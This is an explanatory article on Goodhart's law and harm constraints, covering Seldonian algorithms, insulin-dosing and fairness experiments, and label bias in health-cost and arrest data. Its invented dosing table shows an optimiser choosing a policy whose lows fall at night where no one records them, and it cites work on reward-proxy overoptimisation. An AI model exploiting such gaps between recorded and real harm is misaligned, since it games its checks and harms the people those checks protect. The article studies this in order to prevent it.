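# Goodhart's law and harm constraints: how a system can satisfy a labelled definition of harm while the harm persists

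## From a harm to a measurable constraint

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the remark about monetary policy in 1975, and researchers have since applied it to school tests, police statistics and computer systems that learn from data. Such a system can keep a quantity within a limit only if it can compute that quantity, so people who want it to avoid a harm have to replace the harm with something recorded and countable. The system can then stay within the limit while the harm continues.

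### An insulin dose

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals to keep their blood sugar from rising too high. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma and death. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues used this problem to test a way of limiting learning systems in their 2019 paper, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. In a computer simulation of human metabolism, they had an algorithm improve the rule that sets the dose before a meal. Philip Thomas explained in a UMass Amherst press release that, while improving the rule, the system should make no changes "that would increase the frequency of hypoglycemia".

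The dosing rule is a policy, which is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Training a policy, or any other model, means letting an algorithm adjust the numbers inside it until it scores well on a set of examples. Here the examples were records of simulated days under an older dosing rule.

The examples are often labelled data, meaning each comes with a recorded answer. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 invented job applicants. Each has one number for résumé quality and another for aptitude, judged from how the person later performed. The algorithm looks for the straight line that predicts aptitude from résumé quality with the smallest average squared error. An employer can then use that line to predict the aptitude of new applicants.

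Even this small exercise uses two proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the ones that matter. The employer cares about aptitude but uses a record of performance. The algorithm should make small errors on future applicants, but it can compute its errors only on past ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the second substitution as one case of a general problem, in which people optimise a measure that equals the goal plus some discrepancy.

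### The chain from harm to constraint

The underlying harm is the bad outcome that people want to prevent, whether or not anyone records it. In insulin dosing, it is the harm that low blood sugar does to a person. *Recommendations for recognizing, risk stratifying, treating, and managing children and adolescents* reports that the American Diabetes Association defines hypoglycemia as any episode of abnormally low glucose that exposes someone to potential harm. This definition gives no numbers, and a computer has no way to count potential harm.

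A system can count labels, which are recorded values, often 0 or 1, that mark an outcome as harmful or not. The same clinical article gives two cutoffs for low blood glucose, 70 milligrams per decilitre for an alert and 54 for a clinically important low. A monitor reading could therefore be labelled 1 if it is below 54 and 0 otherwise.

Specialists disagree on how to define severe hypoglycemia. In *Estimating risk of consequences following hypoglycaemia exposure using the Hypo-RESOLVE cohort*, an episode is severe if the person was too impaired to treat it alone, whatever the glucose reading. *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* defines it as a reading below 40 mg/dL. A patient who needs rescuing at 50 is a severe case under the first definition and a moderate one under the second. A patient at 38 who drinks juice unaided is severe only under the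 second. Hospitals also differ on how low an adult's glucose must be before staff must urgently notify a physician. *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* found 73 hospitals that listed such a limit. Fifteen set it at 54 and fifty-one set it lower, including eighteen that set it at 45 or below.

Two of the failures discussed later arise from the label itself. The label may measure something other than the harm, as a glucose reading does for a patient whose impairment begins at an unusual glucose level. It may also be recorded too early to include damage that appears in later years.

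A statistic is a number computed from many labels or errors, such as a rate, a mean or a difference between groups. For patients who wear a continuous glucose monitor, the usual statistic is the share of time below a cutoff. A third failure can occur here, because a statistic can lose information that correct labels contain. Fifteen minutes below 54 mg/dL on each of thirty days adds up to seven and a half hours, about 1 percent of the month. One unbroken low of seven and a half hours gives the same percentage.

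The limit is the value that the statistic must not cross, and the requirement to stay within it is the constraint. Clinical targets use fixed limits: less than 4 percent of the time below 70, and less than 1 percent below 54. Thomas and colleagues used a relative limit. Write h for a score of how much low blood sugar occurred in a day, with especially heavy penalties for dangerous lows, θ₀ for the old dosing rule and θ for the new one. Their constraint is then

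g(θ) = E[h | θ] − E[h | θ₀] ≤ 0,

where E stands for the expected value over days. The new rule may not produce a worse average day than the old one. The true averages are unknown, so they ask that the inequality hold with a chosen high probability, which is the defining feature of what they call a Seldonian algorithm. A relative limit carries over whatever harm the old rule did. If a patient spent 5 percent of the time too low before, a new rule that keeps the same pattern of lows passes.

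The objective is the quantity that the system is there to maximise, in this case good control of blood sugar. The optimiser is whatever does the searching, which can be an algorithm or an office full of people. Its task has the general form

maximise f(θ) subject to s(θ) ≤ c,

with f for the objective, s for the statistic and c for the limit. Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely the process searches for solutions that score well. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of students, whose exam results ordinarily reflect what they know. Under strong enough incentives some of them cheat, and their results rise without their knowledge. The same can happen with a harm label, when a wide search turns up solutions that move the harm to where nobody records it.

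The chain can also fail before it begins, if nobody thinks of a harm. That harm gets no label, and no later step can correct the omission. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not deal with undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

### More is better, or good enough is enough

A designer can include a proxy for harm in a system's objective or use it as a constraint. In the objective, the proxy acts as a penalty. Any reduction in recorded harm raises the score, however low the figure already is, and any increase is acceptable if other parts of the objective improve enough to outweigh it. A constraint instead sets a limit on recorded harm. The system gains nothing by going further below the limit, and no benefit, however large, can justify exceeding it.

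In an invented example, an algorithm has to choose a dosing policy. Benefit is measured in points, and the penalty version subtracts 2 points for each percentage point of recorded time with low blood sugar.

| Policy | Benefit | Recorded time low | Real time low | Benefit minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 3% | 3% | 44 |
| Moderate | 60 | 4% | 4% | 52 |
| Aggressive | 75 | 9% | 9% | 57 |
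| Lows at night | 70 | 4% | 8% | 62 |

Suppose the search covers only the first three policies. With the penalty, the algorithm picks the aggressive policy, because its 15 extra points of benefit exceed its 10 extra points of penalty. With a constraint of at most 4 percent, it picks the moderate one. A constraint removes the need to judge correctly in advance how much benefit should offset a given amount of harm, which setting a penalty requires.

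When the search is widened to include the fourth policy, both versions select it. Half of its low time falls at night and goes unrecorded, because the patients do finger-prick blood tests only by day. The constraint had reduced the benefit by 15 points, the difference between the aggressive and the moderate policy, and the fourth policy recovers 10 of them without changing the recorded figure. A constraint therefore does not remove optimisation pressure. Wherever reducing the harm conflicts with the objective, the best permitted solution tends to be right at the limit, and any gap between recorded and real harm becomes a way to improve the objective.

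The insulin experiment supports the case against penalties. Thomas and colleagues compared their constrained algorithm with a conventional one whose objective already penalised hypoglycemia (low blood sugar). Over 200 simulated trials, the conventional algorithm often returned policies that made hypoglycemia more common. The way its objective weighed hypoglycemia against other goals was probably only part of the problem. The algorithm returned whichever policy it predicted to be best from limited data, and some of those policies were worse than the old rule even on the objective itself, which suggests estimation error. The constrained algorithm did not increase hypoglycemia in any trial, according to the measure its designers had chosen.

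### Where the idea comes from

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and chose to do it through the money supply, which they could manage more directly. Economists can measure the money supply in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, describes this in *Goodhart's law* (2018). He grants that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 would have weakened the relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

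Goodhart made his remark at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first to refer to the law. He said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". By his own account, it was a throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. He explains that the law holds because the people under control change their behaviour to meet the target, and because the authorities, who also want to report success, may adjust their own conduct or overlook the manipulation. The central banks wanted to hold the money supply to a chosen figure, rather than make it as large or as small as possible, so the law's original case is closer to a constraint than to an objective.

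The better-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Many people attribute the sentence to Goodhart, but he credits her with it. She was following Keith Hoskin (McIntyre, 2000), who had put the law in nearly the same words a year earlier. Her version is more sweeping than Goodhart's original, which described a tendency for a relationship between two quantities to break down under pressure. The evidence from machine learning so far fits his more cautious wording. In small simulated worlds, Karwowski and colleagues found that pushing harder on a proxy eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3 percent of experiments. Goodhart used his 1975 wording again in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart,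 2023), which concerns people who alter their own data because they know how a published model will score it.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion first. He presented an earlier version of his paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference. He argued that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. His evidence, reprinted in Campbell (2011), was by his own description mostly anecdotal, but several of the cases involve measures of harm. Where officials judged police departments by the share of crimes solved, some officers didn't record complaints until they had solved the crimes. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to other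 unsolved burglaries, and the researcher who studied this believed that many of these confessions were false. Campbell also concluded that President Nixon's crackdown on crime mainly affected the crime figures, because police recorded fewer offences and moved others into less serious categories.

One of Campbell's comparisons suggests that the trouble comes from using a number to make decisions rather than from recording it carelessly. In Chicago, the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right. Votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while nobody had based political decisions on the census until recently.

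*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an updated version of a 1975 article, describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company measured errors by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Patients complained loudly when they received too little but often kept quiet when they received too much. The physician's statement often didn't make clear which of two operations a patient had received, and writing to ask would have delayed payment, which the company wanted made within two days. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

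That office contains the whole chain, with the clerks as the optimiser. If half of 1,000 unclear claims are for the cheaper operation, a clerk who always pays the lower amount underpays 500 patients, while one who always pays the higher amount overpays the other 500. If every underpaid patient complains and no overpaid patient does, the company records 500 errors for the first clerk and none for the second.

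## How user-labelled harms become a statistical guarantee

The insurance company counted the errors that were easiest to count. Thomas and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the user, the person who applies the learning algorithm. The algorithm then returns a result only if it passes a statistical test on the user's measure. They call these algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, who works with probabilities, unlike Asimov's robots, which follow absolute laws.

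### The requirement

A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the training data. The algorithm, a, turns a data set into a solution, such as a fitted line or a dosing policy, so a(D) is the solution it produces from D. The function g scores each solution's undesirable behaviour, and any score above zero is unacceptable. The user chooses δ, the highest probability they will tolerate of getting an unacceptable solution. A user who picks 0.05 wants the algorithm to avoid unacceptable solutions at least 95 percent of the time.

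Only the data are random, since a different month of records from the same patient could have led the algorithm to a different dosing policy. Any given policy either makes low blood sugar more common or doesn't, so it makes no sense to assign it a probability of being safe. If many researchers each collected their own data from the same source and ran the algorithm, at most about 5 in 100 would end up with an unacceptable solution.

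If the algorithm searches among all the solutions that look safe in the data, it may choose a bad one that looks safe by luck. If each of 1,000 bad solutions has a 5 percent chance of looking safe, some probably will, and a search for the highest score may well choose one of them. Thomas and colleagues show that the probability of an unsafe result can then be as high as δ times the number of possible solutions, up to a maximum of 1.

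### Testing one candidate on fresh data

The basic algorithm avoids this problem by testing a single solution on data that played no part in choosing it:

1. Split the data in two. In the version for predicting grades, 20 percent goes to choosing a solution and 80 percent to testing it.
2. Use the first part to find a candidate that scores well on the objective and looks likely to pass the test. The algorithm doubles the test's margin of error at this stage, because an overoptimistic choice would fail later.
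3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on g for the candidate, which is the average in the data plus a margin of error.
4. If the bound is zero or less, return the candidate. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The two main ways to calculate the margin are Hoeffding's inequality and Student's t-test. Hoeffding's inequality gives b√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) for m independent measurements that span a range of b. This margin is wide, but it holds for any distribution of the measurements. The t-test gives a narrower margin by using how much the measurements actually vary, but it assumes that their average follows a bell curve. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on such an approximation. Both of their main experiments use the t-test, so the 95 percent confidence level in their results is approximate.

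"No solution found" can mean that there is too little data, or that the user has asked for something impossible. For example, if one group of job applicants has an average aptitude two points above another's, no algorithm can give the two groups both equal average predictions and equal average errors. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that never found a solution would satisfy the requirement perfectly, so the designer's objective has to give such an algorithm a low score.

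### From labels to a harm rate

The user still has to tell the algorithm what g is. UMass' *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial on these algorithms, shows how g can come from simple labels. Let l(θ) be 1 if the user considers an outcome under solution θ harmful, and 0 otherwise. Let θ₀ be the solution now in use. For each case in the data, calculate

ĝ = l(θ) − l(θ₀).

This is −1 if the new solution avoids a harm, +1 if it causes one, and 0 if it makes no difference. The average of a label that is always 0 or 1 is just the share of 1s, so the expected value of ĝ is a difference between two rates:

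g(θ) = Pr(U | θ) − Pr(U | θ₀),

where U is the event that an outcome gets the label 1. Putting this into the requirement gives

Pr( Pr(U | a(D)) ≤ Pr(U | θ₀) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probabilities are harm rates, and the outer probability is over the random sampling of the data. The probability that the algorithm returns a solution that raises the rate of labelled harm is at most δ.

In an invented example, a hospital tests a new program for reading scans. The label is 1 when a program calls a malignant tumour benign. On 1,000 test scans, the new program avoids 50 of the old program's misses but adds 20 of its own, so the average of ĝ is −0.03. With δ at 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 0.077. The resulting bound of 0.047 is above zero, so the algorithm returns no solution. The t-test adds a margin of only 0.014, which gives a bound of −0.016, so the algorithm returns the new program.

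The derivation works the same way whatever the labels mean. If the hospital's records wrongly list some malignant tumours as benign, U leaves out any misses of those tumours, and the guarantee holds for the miss rate calculated without them.

The user can also replace l(θ₀) with a fixed number p, which avoids the weakness of a relative limit. The probability that the algorithm returns a solution with a harm rate above p is then at most δ.

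Labelling is easiest for policies, because the user only has to mark what happened. The calculation is harder, because nobody knows what would have happened on the same days under a new policy. The algorithm estimates this by importance sampling, which reweights the recorded days. If the new policy would choose a certain dose twice as often as the old one did, the days with that dose count double. This works only if the old policy varied its doses enough to reveal the effects of the alternatives.

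### Typing a formula instead

Some harms don't appear in any single outcome. If a program underestimates women by a little and overestimates men by a little, no individual prediction deserves a 1. For such cases Thomas and colleagues built a second interface, in which the user types a formula. UMass' *AI Safety* gives the example

|FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1,

where FN is the false negative rate, the share of true positives that the program misses.

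The algorithm calculates a range for each rate, then uses those ranges in the formula to get a range for the result. Suppose the data put the rate for men between 0.18 and 0.22 and the rate for women between 0.24 and 0.29. The gap could then be anything from 0.02 to 0.11. The upper end is over the limit, so the candidate fails, even though the midpoints of the two ranges differ by 0.065. With more data, the ranges would shrink and the same candidate might pass.

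In *Seldonian Toolkit*, Hoag, Kostas and colleagues turned this interface into software with drag-and-drop building blocks. They also describe a chess robot that broke a child's finger, a harm that a non-expert would struggle to put into a formula but that anyone who saw it could label. Labels suit harms like this, which people can recognise but not easily define, while formulas suit harms that people can define but not see in a single case. Both depend on records, since a false negative rate is accurate only if the records correctly show who was truly positive.

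### Predicting students' grades

The first experiment used the records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The algorithms had to predict each student's average grade over three semesters at university, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. Thomas and colleagues defined an error as the predicted grade minus the actual one, and set

g(θ) = |mean error for women − mean error for men| − 0.05,

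with δ also at 0.05. They predicted each student's grade after training on all the others. The table gives the resulting gaps, and a negative number means that the method underestimated women relative to men.

| Method | Mean error for women minus mean error for men |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Linear regression, penalty weight 0.1 | −0.26 |
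| Linear regression, penalty weight 1 | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |

The quasi-Seldonian algorithm found a solution every time. Its predictions were slightly less accurate overall, which was the price of the smaller gap.

A method with no information about gender, and no aim except accuracy, can still produce such a gap. Thomas and colleagues explain how with their invented job applicants. Half belong to a group with an average aptitude of 1, and half to a group with an average of −1. Résumé quality equals aptitude plus random noise. Because of the noise, the most accurate prediction of aptitude is only two-thirds of the résumé score. On average, predictions are a third of a point too low for the first group and a third of a point too high for the second, a gap of 0.67. More data would not remove the gap, because the line with the smallest squared error produces it.

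In the same example, greater certainty required more data. With a limit of 0.1 on the gap, the t-test version needed about 10,000 applicants to find a solution more than half the time, while the version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000.

Thomas and colleagues then changed the task to predicting whether a student's average would reach 3.0, and tried five published definitions of fairness in turn. They ran 250 trials at each data set size. The Seldonian algorithms violated the chosen definition in fewer than 5 percent of trials throughout. Two existing methods for fair classification each violated at least one definition, partly because their designers had built them for particular definitions. With little data, they often violated those definitions as well.

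### Dosing insulin

For the insulin experiment, Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. The simulated patient ate three meals a day of random size at random times. The dosing rule had two adjustable numbers, one for the carbohydrates in the meal and one for the patient's current blood sugar. A physician would set a range for each, and the algorithm could choose among 27 narrower ranges inside it.

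With so few options, the algorithm didn't need to split the data. It tested all 27 candidates on the same records and made each test stricter by dividing δ by 28, to cover the candidates and the current policy. Each bound then had a probability of about 0.0018 of being wrong, and the probability that any of them was wrong was at most 0.05. The algorithm then returned the candidate with the best predicted blood sugar control among those that passed.

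In the 200 main trials of this experiment, Thomas and colleagues measured harm with a graded score. Every minute with blood sugar below 108 mg/dL added to the score in proportion to the square of the shortfall, so a minute at 54 counted about twice as much as a minute at 70. UMass describes the experiment differently, as one in which a medical researcher marks the blood sugar traces that contain a dangerous low. Thomas and colleagues also ran 32 trials with a measure closer to a label, counting each minute at or below 70 as 1 and every other minute as 0. The algorithm again stayed well under the 5 percent limit, but it needed more data. They think this is because fewer readings contributed to the measure.

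The algorithm never made the low blood sugar score worse in the 200 main trials, and it always found a new policy once it had about five months of data. It began to return policies frequently at around 75 days. The conventional algorithm's policies became safe 95 percent of the time at roughly the same point, so the guarantee caused little delay in this case.

The share of time at or below 70 never rose either, although the constraint was on the graded score. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test of whether the score can fall while time at or below 70 rises, because a search over 27 ranges for two numbers offers little opportunity to find such a policy.

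Time with high blood sugar increased. No constraint prohibited this, and for this patient and these ranges, reducing the time with low blood sugar increased the time with high blood sugar. When Thomas and colleagues constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned "no solution found" in all 32 trials. They checked the 27 candidates and confirmed that none could improve the objective without increasing the time with high blood sugar.

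### What the guarantee covers

The 5 percent is a share of all runs, including those that end with no solution. If every candidate is slightly worse than the current policy, the algorithm will return one in at most about 5 runs out of 100, as guaranteed, but every policy it returns will be harmful. A user who receives a policy therefore cannot conclude that it has a 95 percent chance of being safe.

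The guarantee also does not cover each group of people separately, because the constraint applies to an average, which can hide worse results for some groups.

The test assumes that future cases come from the same source as the data. A patient who takes up running or changes diet may no longer resemble their earlier records. Thomas and colleagues list slight changes in the data as a question for future work. Hoag and colleagues mention later Seldonian algorithms for such changes and for long-term fairness.

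Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. If a clinic reruns the algorithm every month with δ at 0.05, the probability of at least one harmful policy in a year can reach 60 percent. UMass also says that if a run finds no solution, the next run must use entirely new data for its test. Otherwise a user could keep trying until a bad candidate passed by luck.

The safety of returning "No solution found" also depends on what happens next. A clinic can keep its current dosing rule, but Thomas and colleagues say their framework may not be suitable when someone must make a decision and has nothing to fall back on.

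They are equally open about the choice of g. They exclude harms that the user never considered, and they do not suggest that their measure of discrimination "captures all possible types". For example, it allows average predictions to differ between men and women as long as the average errors are close. For insulin, they leave practitioners to decide whether to count time spent with low blood sugar or weight it by severity, and whether to accept a little more mild hypoglycemia in exchange for much less high blood sugar.

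### The case against a penalty

Thomas and colleagues still think a constraint chosen by the user is better than a penalty in the objective, for two reasons. One is that the user can understand the number they have to choose. A limit of 0.05 on the gap in the grade experiment means 0.05 grade points, whereas the effect of a penalty weight depends on how large the other errors are. In the job applicant example, a weight of about 4.9 was needed to bring the average gap down to 0.1, and Thomas and colleagues found that number by generating far more data than a real employer would have.

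The other reason is that even a well-chosen weight comes with no test of whether the solution will stay within the limit on new data. In the grade experiment, a weight of 1 brought the average gap to −0.04, inside the limit. But Thomas and colleagues estimated that the method still exceeded the limit more than 5 percent of the time. With little data, an algorithm can find a solution that shows no gap in the sample but produces a large gap among future applicants.

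This second argument supports testing on fresh data more than constraints, and the two approaches can be combined. Thomas and colleagues ran versions of their algorithm with both a penalty in the objective and the final test. With a penalty weight of 1, the gap fell to 0.01.

Neither argument addresses whether the user has picked the right thing to measure. An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), warns that maximising an objective that seems reasonable can lead to unacceptable behaviour. Enforcing a constraint that seems reasonable can too, and a test on fresh data cannot reveal the problem, because the fresh data are labelled the same way.

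### Later guarantees

Other researchers have reused the framework with few changes. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) tests a set of candidate policies for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the framework to language models.

*SMC-ES* (2026) guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that a policy's probability of breaking a safety rule or earning less than a stated minimum reward is at most ε. This resembles the labelling interface with a fixed limit p, except that earning too little reward also counts as a failure.

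*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy, whose average harm is already within the user's limit, α. It then trains a more ambitious policy and blends the two by capping how much more likely any action can become than it was under the safe policy. The method raises the cap step by step and stops before the estimated harm exceeds α. If even the lowest cap fails, it keeps the safe policy. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of symbols in a task that imitated the design of biological molecules, and infeasible sequences were labelled as harm. Without the cap, more than 80 percent of the proposals became infeasible. Moderate values of α reduced that share and led to slightly better sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible ones.

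This method needs a safe policy to start from, whereas the labelling interface can use any current policy as its baseline. Its guarantee for any single run is also weaker. Prinster and colleagues bound the average harm over all the data sets the user might have collected, plus a small term for how much the cap depends on any one data point. Suppose α is 0.05, and the method produces a policy with a harm rate of 0.02 for nine data sets out of ten and 0.30 for the tenth. The average, 0.048, is within the limit. But the harm rate exceeds 0.05 in 10 percent of runs, and a Seldonian algorithm with p and δ both at 0.05 allows that in at most 5 percent.

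## When the label measures something other than the harm

A Seldonian guarantee covers only labelled harm, and a label can misrepresent the underlying harm in three ways. It can measure something else, as hospital bills do when used to judge how ill patients are. It can record the harm more fully for some people than for others, as arrest records do when police patrol some streets more than others. Or it can be too coarse, putting mild and deadly cases in the same category.

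Label bias is a systematic difference between the recorded label and the outcome it stands for. Unlike random measurement errors, which tend to cancel out over many cases, this difference remains. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on proxy labels, compares label bias to a lack of construct validity, which means that a measure doesn't adequately capture the concept it is meant to capture.

### Mild and severe lows

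Suppose a clinic labels a day harmful if a patient's blood sugar falls below 70 mg/dL at any point. Policy A is the current dosing rule and policy B is a proposed replacement. The figures are invented.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful days in 100 | 10 | 8 |
| Days with a low of 65 | 10 | 4 |
| Days with a low of 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Severity score | 18,490 | 25,892 |

B satisfies the constraint that harmful days must not become more common. With enough data, a Seldonian algorithm would return B with high confidence. But B is more dangerous, because it takes the patient to 40 on four days, far below the 54 that doctors consider clinically important, while A never goes below 65.

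In their main insulin trials, Thomas and colleagues used a severity-weighted score that avoids this problem. It is based on the square of the shortfall below 108 mg/dL, so a reading of 65, which is 43 short, gives 1,849, and a reading of 40, which is 68 short, gives 4,624. If every low lasts equally long and the days are otherwise alike, B scores 40 percent worse than A and fails.

The weights also reflect a judgement. On this score, one day at 40 counts the same as two and a half days at 65, so a policy with three days at 40 and no other lows would pass when compared with policy A. A doctor who thinks a single low of 40 is worse than ten lows of 65 would need steeper weights, or a separate constraint on readings below 54.

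### Medical costs as a label for illness

Many US health systems run programs that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. The programs are expensive, so algorithms help choose the patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such algorithms to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, drawing on its inputs, its scores and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

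The score was supposed to show who needed care, but its label was the total cost of a patient's care over the year. The algorithm predicted that cost from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the score was calibrated, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. With R for the score and Y for the outcome, this requires

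E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

The answer depends on what Y is.

| Outcome | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was well calibrated for cost, and a constraint requiring this would have been easy to meet. But it was poorly calibrated for health. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions than White patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

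The two results are consistent because Black patients' care cost less, by an average of $1,801 a year among people with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other obstacles that could explain the difference, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

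A cost label measures spending rather than illness, and the relation between the two differs by race. Suppose each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year to treat in one group and $1,600 in the other. A patient with four conditions in the first group and a patient with five in the second both cost $8,000. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly gives them the same score even though the second patient is sicker, so improving its accuracy cannot close the gap.

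To estimate how many people this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They then trained three new algorithms in the same way but with different labels, and looked at the 3 percent of patients each ranked highest.

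| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The algorithms' overall performance differs by only a few percentage points, but the Black share of the group nearly doubles from the first label to the last. That share stays well below 46.5 percent, probably in part because the simulation sorted patients by the illnesses they turned out to have, information no algorithm has in advance.

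Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same data and training method. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. This was a first test, and the researchers hoped a later version of the product would include the improvement.

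Whether the industry followed is less clear. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) still describes tools that predict cost as widely deployed, but it cites the 2019 study for this, so it is weak evidence about what any company has changed since then. The paper also explains that the label persists because hospitals and insurers collect much of their data to support billing, so they already have cost figures.

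Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. For example, an auditor of the health algorithm who had only the scores and the costs would have found almost nothing wrong. The paper's title echoes Kerr's article on misplaced rewards.

### Arrest as a label for crime

Judges in the United States often use a statistical estimate of the danger an arrested person poses to the public when deciding whether to detain that person before trial. The harm is future crime, but developers train the models on later arrests and convictions because nobody has a record of every crime.

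Arrest depends on what people do and on how closely the police watch them. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites a study of Seattle in which concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Another study used the movement of mobile phones to measure speeding and found that the number of tickets differed between neighbourhoods even when drivers sped equally often.

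Developers commonly give a model all the information available, assuming that more can only help. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra information can do harm when the label is biased. In a hypothetical group of 200 people with the same number of past arrests, half come from a heavily policed area and half from a lightly policed one. People under heavy policing build up the same arrest record with fewer crimes, so those from the heavily policed area have probably committed fewer crimes than the others, and may commit fewer in future.

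| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Commit a crime next year | 40 | 50 |
| Police arrest | 30 | 20 |
| Predicted risk, area left out | 25% | 25% |
| Predicted risk, area included | 30% | 20% |

Including the area makes the predictions of arrest exactly right for both groups but makes the predictions of crime worse. The average squared gap between predicted risk and the true crime rate rises from 0.0425 to 0.05, and the model now ranks the safer group as more dangerous.

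A limit on arrests can fail in the same way. Suppose a court requires that no more than 25 percent of the people it releases are later arrested. If it releases everyone from the lightly policed area, police arrest 20 percent of them, which meets the limit, but 50 people commit crimes. If it releases everyone from the heavily policed area, police arrest 30 percent, which breaks the limit, although only 40 people commit crimes.

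The theorem states when this happens. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the label, X the features already in the model and Z the feature under consideration. The simple model predicts Ŷ_X = E[Y′ | X] and the complex model predicts Ŷ_XZ = E[Y′ | X, Z]. The complex model's mean squared error on the true outcome, minus the simple model's, is

V − 2E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y | X)],

where V = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)].

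V is the amount by which the new feature improves predictions of the label, and it is never negative. The covariance measures how the complex model's predictions vary with the true outcome among people with the same X. Adding the feature makes predictions of the true outcome worse whenever the covariance is less than half of V, even if the covariance is positive. In the example, V is 0.0025 and the covariance is −0.0025, so the difference is 0.0075, which matches the rise from 0.0425 to 0.05.

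For a single feature with a linear effect on the prediction, a simpler rule is to leave it out if, among otherwise similar people, it is associated with the label and the true outcome in opposite directions, or has no relation to the true outcome. When the label differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, the usual advice is correct and more information generally helps.

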